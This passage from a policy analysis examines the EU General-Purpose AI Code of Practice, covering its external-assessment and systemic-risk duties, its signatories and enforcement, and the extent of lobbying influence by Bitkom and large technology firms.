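The best argument against the search is that other laws already deal with many of these risks. In March, the drafters themselves said they had left some serious risks off the mandatory list because the Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act handled them better. A provider could spend a lot of time documenting why privacy or hateful content is not a systemic risk of its model, even though other regulators already supervise both. That supports a short first screening but not dropping the search, because those laws were not written to find new kinds of harm from new models.

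The required search for systemic risks passes the test for overreach because it specifies a duty that the Act already contains. Bitkom was right that the drafters had tightened this requirement, but the change brought it closer to Article 55.

### External assessment

The third draft would have required signatories, from 2 November 2025, to have independent assessors examine every systemic risk they had identified in one of the most capable models before releasing it. It exempted models that were derived from, or at least as safe as, models that had already passed. A provider that could not find a qualified assessor could go ahead but had to take the added uncertainty into account. The drafters delayed the requirement until November because companies had told them there were not yet enough competent evaluators.

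The unsigned *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* contains the fullest industry argument against this duty. The Lobbyregister (2025) lists it as sent to the German economics ministry on 8 April, and matching timestamps in the register suggest that it came from Microsoft's German subsidiary. According to the paper, the Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not prescribe how, and Recital 114 allows internal or external testing "as appropriate". The paper also argues that the science of evaluation is young, that few outsiders have the necessary expertise, and that compulsory tests would use up limited resources without clear benefit.

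The legal argument is good. Article 55 requires the provider to "perform model evaluation" but does not mention outside testers. The draft cited Recital 114 in support, but a recital cannot make a permitted method compulsory. Article 56 was a better basis because it allows a code to set out procedures for assessing systemic risks, which can include outside review. The duty to use outside testers is therefore defensible, but of the measures in the safety chapter discussed here, it comes closest to adding something that the legislators left open.

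The main argument for independent checks is that a company has strong reasons to find a model's risks acceptable once it has spent a fortune on the model and announced a launch date. Its staff may know the model better than anyone else and still be under pressure to reach that conclusion. They may also share blind spots with the people who built it.

Torchio and Goodger welcomed the final Code's requirement for outside evaluations. Küsters thought that even the March version had restricted external audits too much, and warned that this favoured dominant companies, which can carry out internal audits more easily. His competition argument is debatable, because hiring outside auditors is also expensive, and small developers may find it harder to attract them.

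Samwald and colleagues kept the duty in the final text but moved it to an appendix. Independent evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk, alongside the provider's own staff, with two exceptions:

- the model is similarly safe as, or safer than, a reference model, judging by benchmark scores, foreseeable risk scenarios and known differences between the two;
- the provider has searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified.

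A provider that relies on either exception must justify doing so in its report to the AI Office. The reference model can have been on the market before the chapter appeared, as long as the provider knows enough about it and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. This could exempt many modest updates. Torchio and Goodger expected outside evaluation to become the norm for new models anyway, because companies want each release to be better than the last.

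These exceptions are close to the industry paper's proposal. Under that proposal, the Code would have encouraged external assessment rather than required it, and only when the model posed additional risks, qualified assessors were available, and the provider lacked sufficient expertise of its own. The final text adopts the first two conditions in substance but not the third, so a company with excellent internal testers must still look for outside ones. This follows from the argument about incentives, since expertise does not make a company independent of its own commercial interests.

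After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safety measures, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

Bitkom's position on external assessment is unknown. Neither its June paper nor its July press release mentions the subject. Bitkom had earlier asked for flexibility in how providers assess risks, which is consistent with either opposing compulsory external assessment or accepting it if the choice of evaluator and method is left open.

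### From 16 commitments to 10

The March draft contained 16 commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission's list, and the final chapter has ten. The drop looks larger than it was because the drafters moved much of the material elsewhere.

| Separate commitment in the third draft | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Assessment throughout the model's life | Moved to the commitment on the provider's safety framework |
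| Adequacy assessments | General review of the framework kept; separate assessment for each model dropped |
| Independent external assessors | Moved to the rules on evaluation and monitoring |
| No retaliation against staff who report risks | Became an example of a healthy risk culture |
| Notifications to the AI Office | Divided between the commitments on the framework and on model reports |
| Documentation; public transparency | Merged into one commitment |

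The European Commission's March text included a burdensome requirement, later dropped, to assess each model. A provider had to send the AI Office an assessment within four weeks of notifying it that a model had met or would meet the criterion for systemic risk. The assessment had to include forecasts of the model's capabilities, any test results so far, plans for reducing risks, and an account of dangers during development. The industry paper objected that much of this would be due before training had finished, when the information would be incomplete and possibly misleading.

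In the final version, the provider must complete its general safety framework within the same four weeks, but the full report on the model is due only when the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider can submit most of the report up to 15 business days later. Torchio and Goodger regretted this because regulators may learn about a dangerous capability too late. Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, so the drafters had a basis in the Act for asking earlier. They seem to have dropped the duty because of the paperwork.

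The drafters also dropped a duty on larger companies to share evaluation tools and best practices with others in the field. A recital in the final text only recognises the advantages of sharing. The cut was sensible because Article 55 requires providers to deal with the risks of their own models, not to help their competitors.

On "Sicherheit", which covers both safety and security, Bitkom welcomed a stronger focus on results and the decision not to prescribe specific methods. It gave no example, but the rules on testing provide one. The March draft required evaluation results to be rigorous enough for a major machine-learning conference or a scientific journal in the top quartile of its field. The July version required them to be valid and reproducible, and let the provider choose how to show this.

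The security rules fit Bitkom's description less well, because the final text gave companies more freedom over the result as well as the methods. The third draft set a target of protection at least equivalent to level SL3 on a scale from the US research organisation RAND. The final text lets each provider define its own security goal, which must at least cover threats from insiders and from a capable group of outside attackers (about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million). It still lists many specific methods, such as multi-factor authentication and encryption of the model's parameters, but providers can replace them with others that achieve the same objective.

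Some changes reduced the work, but signatories must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years, up from three in the March draft.

More freedom over methods also does little to address Bitkom's main concern. A company testing whether its model can write malware benefits from this freedom because it has several tools to choose from. But Bitkom saw hardly any established methods for assessing risks to democracy or fundamental rights, so a company would have to invent its own and hope that the AI Office accepts it. A prescribed method would have given more certainty about these risks, but Bitkom had asked the drafters not to lock in particular technical solutions.

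## Who signed the Code, and how far Bitkom shaped it

Only providers of general-purpose models, and companies that may become providers, can sign the Code. Bitkom itself could not sign, so the developers among its members decided whether to accept the Code.

### What a signature brings

The European Commission says the AI Office will focus its supervision of signatories on whether they keep their commitments. A provider may opt out of a chapter, but it then cannot use the Code to show it meets the duties in that chapter. It can also withdraw its signature at any time.

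A provider that does not sign the Code must report its own measures to the AI Office and show how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's measures. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models than a signatory, because the AI Office will know less about how the provider operates. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were also expected to face smaller fines.

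The gap analysis somewhat supports the worry that a voluntary code could become the standard for everyone, but the Commission gives the analysis only as an example of how to show compliance.

### Who signed

The Commission announced 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply (Kroet, 2025, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*). By April 2026 there were 28, not counting xAI. On 9 September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 names. Eight small firms had disappeared from the list and one, AI Studio Delta, had joined. The page does not explain the departures.

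The 21 include most of the best-known Western developers:

- from the United States, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI;
- from France, Mistral AI;
- from Germany, Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs.

Canada's Cohere has also signed. A week after the date of that list, Cohere (2026) announced an agreement to combine with Aleph Alpha, so two of the signatories may soon be one company.

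xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The quoted statement does not identify those measures. Meta had already used the phrase "regulatory overreach" about the second draft, in a confidential lobby paper that campaigners later obtained. Between that draft and the final text, the drafters removed much of what had gone beyond the Act on copyright and documentation, but Meta's complaint stayed much the same.

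No Chinese developer, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, is on the list of signatories, and neither is Apple. Meta gave its reasons in its announcement, but the list does not show why these companies are absent. Any of them that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must still comply with the Act.

Google signed the Code despite reservations. It said that the final text came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals, but that the Act and the Code still risked slowing down AI in Europe. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was more positive, telling Reuters that he welcomed the AI Office's "direct engagement" with industry, in remarks reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

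### Bitkom's members and the split

Two of the signatories were certainly Bitkom members, because the heads of Aleph Alpha and of Microsoft's German business sat on its presidium. Nearly all the global technology companies belong to Bitkom, so other large signatories and Meta are probably members too, but this does not prove that any one of them is. Bitkom said that 0.4% of its members, or about nine companies, had a Chinese parent.

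If Meta is a member, Bitkom was speaking for companies that made opposite decisions about signing the Code. Its rules give it a way to handle this, because they commit it to representing the common interests of the industry rather than those of individual companies. In July 2025, Bitkom judged that the Code had become simpler and closer to the Act but was still objectionable in places. That view would have suited Google, which signed, and could have suited a company that refused.

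Such a broad position gives little guidance on whether the Code was acceptable. Most Bitkom members never had to consider signing it anyway, though those that buy access to a model have an interest in how well the provider documents it.

### The grace period

In June 2025, with the Code running late, Bitkom asked that providers who signed it get enough time after 2 August to implement its measures.

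They largely got it. The duties still began on 2 August, but the AI Office promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. The European Commission said the Office would "not reproach them for violating the AI Act" and would help them towards full compliance. It gave the Code's cybersecurity measures as an example of what might take time.

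This was a limited concession, because the Act already delayed the Commission's enforcement powers until 2 August 2026 for signatories and everyone else, and gave models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Signatories mainly gained the assurance that an unfinished measure would not count as a breach.

Like Bitkom, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens and Mistral, asked for more time. They called for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act in the week the Code appeared (Euronews, 2025), but Mistral still signed the Code afterwards.

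### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now demand information, test models, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, whichever is higher. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission described informal "technical compliance dialogues" as its first choice and said it would use the formal powers where the dialogues were not enough.

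On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, described the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Both companies have signed the Code, so signing it does not exempt a provider from questions about safety incidents.

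The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, did not delay these powers. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, until December 2027, or August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Before the package was adopted, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had pointed out that this delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

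Bitkom had asked for the high-risk rules to be postponed by at least 24 months. High-risk systems outside regulated products got 16.

### Who had access to the drafters

The most detailed account of access comes from campaigners against corporate lobbying. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory with the German group LobbyControl, relied on interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on lobby papers, some confidential.

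The two groups found that the working group chairs held separate workshops for model providers. The reported list of invitees included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, as well as some European developers, including Mistral. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to insiders, never received the minutes, despite a commitment to share them. In the general meetings, they had to submit questions in advance through an online platform, where other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Civil-society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

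The excluded organisations included representatives of European companies, so Bitkom was probably one of them, though the investigation does not mention Bitkom. Microsoft, however, was on the list, and Bitkom's members could presumably make the same points in the workshops that the association made outside them.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the findings, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. He said that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The Commission could also point to the scale of the consultation, which it later put at more than 1,400 participants, 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

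Those figures show that many people could comment, but providers also had workshops reserved for them, which Regnier's reply does not account for. A better defence would have been that the companies that have to carry out a measure often know best whether it is feasible, and that Article 56 gives providers a more direct role than industry bodies or civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all.

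In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access near the end of the drafting process.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office. In June 2025 they announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, arguing that two of the firms, Wavestone and Intellera, had a commercial interest in the rules, according to Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Intellera belongs to Accenture, whose German head was then a vice-president of Bitkom, but this connection is not evidence of influence. Insiders said the consultants managed contacts, prepared meetings and summarised comments, and nothing suggests they did anything for Bitkom.

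### Requests that were met and requests that caused a change

The campaigners' best evidence comes from specific edits. In their papers on the second draft, Google and Microsoft asked in identical words for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the mandatory risks to the optional ones, and the drafters moved it in the third draft. Both companies also objected that the copyright checks on third-party datasets would reverse the burden of proof, and the drafters weakened those checks too.

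Here a specific request came before a matching change. The drafters might still have reached the same view on their own or been persuaded by other commenters, so even this evidence doesn't prove that the companies caused the change. There is no comparable evidence for Bitkom, because no submission from it on any of the three drafts is public.

| Bitkom's position | Outcome | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
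| Welcomed the end of checks on third-party datasets | Weakened in March 2025, dropped in July | Google and Microsoft had objected to the second draft |
| Wanted flexibility in managing risks | Largely granted on testing and security methods | Other industry groups wanted fewer prescriptions |
| Wanted extra time for signatories | Good-faith treatment in the first year | The Code was late, and company heads wanted a longer pause |
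| Wanted ordinary fine-tuning left outside the rules | Commission guidelines set a high threshold | Other associations had raised it, and the AI Office was already consulting on it |
| Opposed an open-ended search for risks | Search tightened | Members of Parliament and civil society wanted more |

Bitkom got much of what it wanted on the first four points, but each outcome has at least one other plausible explanation. Bitkom's only recorded approval of the change on datasets came after it was made. The request for extra time is the closest match, since Bitkom asked in June 2025 and the AI Office made its offer the following month. But any regulator that publishes a code so late has an obvious reason to be lenient.

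The Commission's politics may have shaped the Code more than any single lobby paper did. In February 2025, a month before the third draft, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". Meta and Google had criticised the Code a week earlier. In April, the US government wrote to the Commission opposing the Code. When Bitkom and other associations sent their joint letter that month, simplification was already Commission policy, and the letter cited that policy.

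The large providers could also threaten not to sign the Code, which Bitkom could not. Meta's chief lobbyist had said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. One civil-society participant told the campaigners that a code the leading developers ignored would be of little use. The drafters therefore had a reason to listen to each of these companies separately, while Bitkom could rely only on its arguments and the weight of its membership.

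Bitkom may still have had some influence. It had the staff to raise the Code with German ministries, and the member states had a say in approving the Code through the AI Board. Bitkom probably strengthened demands that larger companies and other associations were already making. The record does not support attributing more influence to it than that.

Industry as a whole did not get everything it wanted either, since the drafters kept external evaluation of the most capable models. But some critics think the concessions went too far. In February 2026, the European Ombudswoman opened an inquiry after a member of the European Parliament complained that the Code exempts providers from recording some of the energy data the Act requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*.

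Signatories will keep a more direct way to influence the Code than Bitkom has. They have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. The AI Office will also review the Code at least every two years and share any new version with the signatories, who can then decide again whether to sign.
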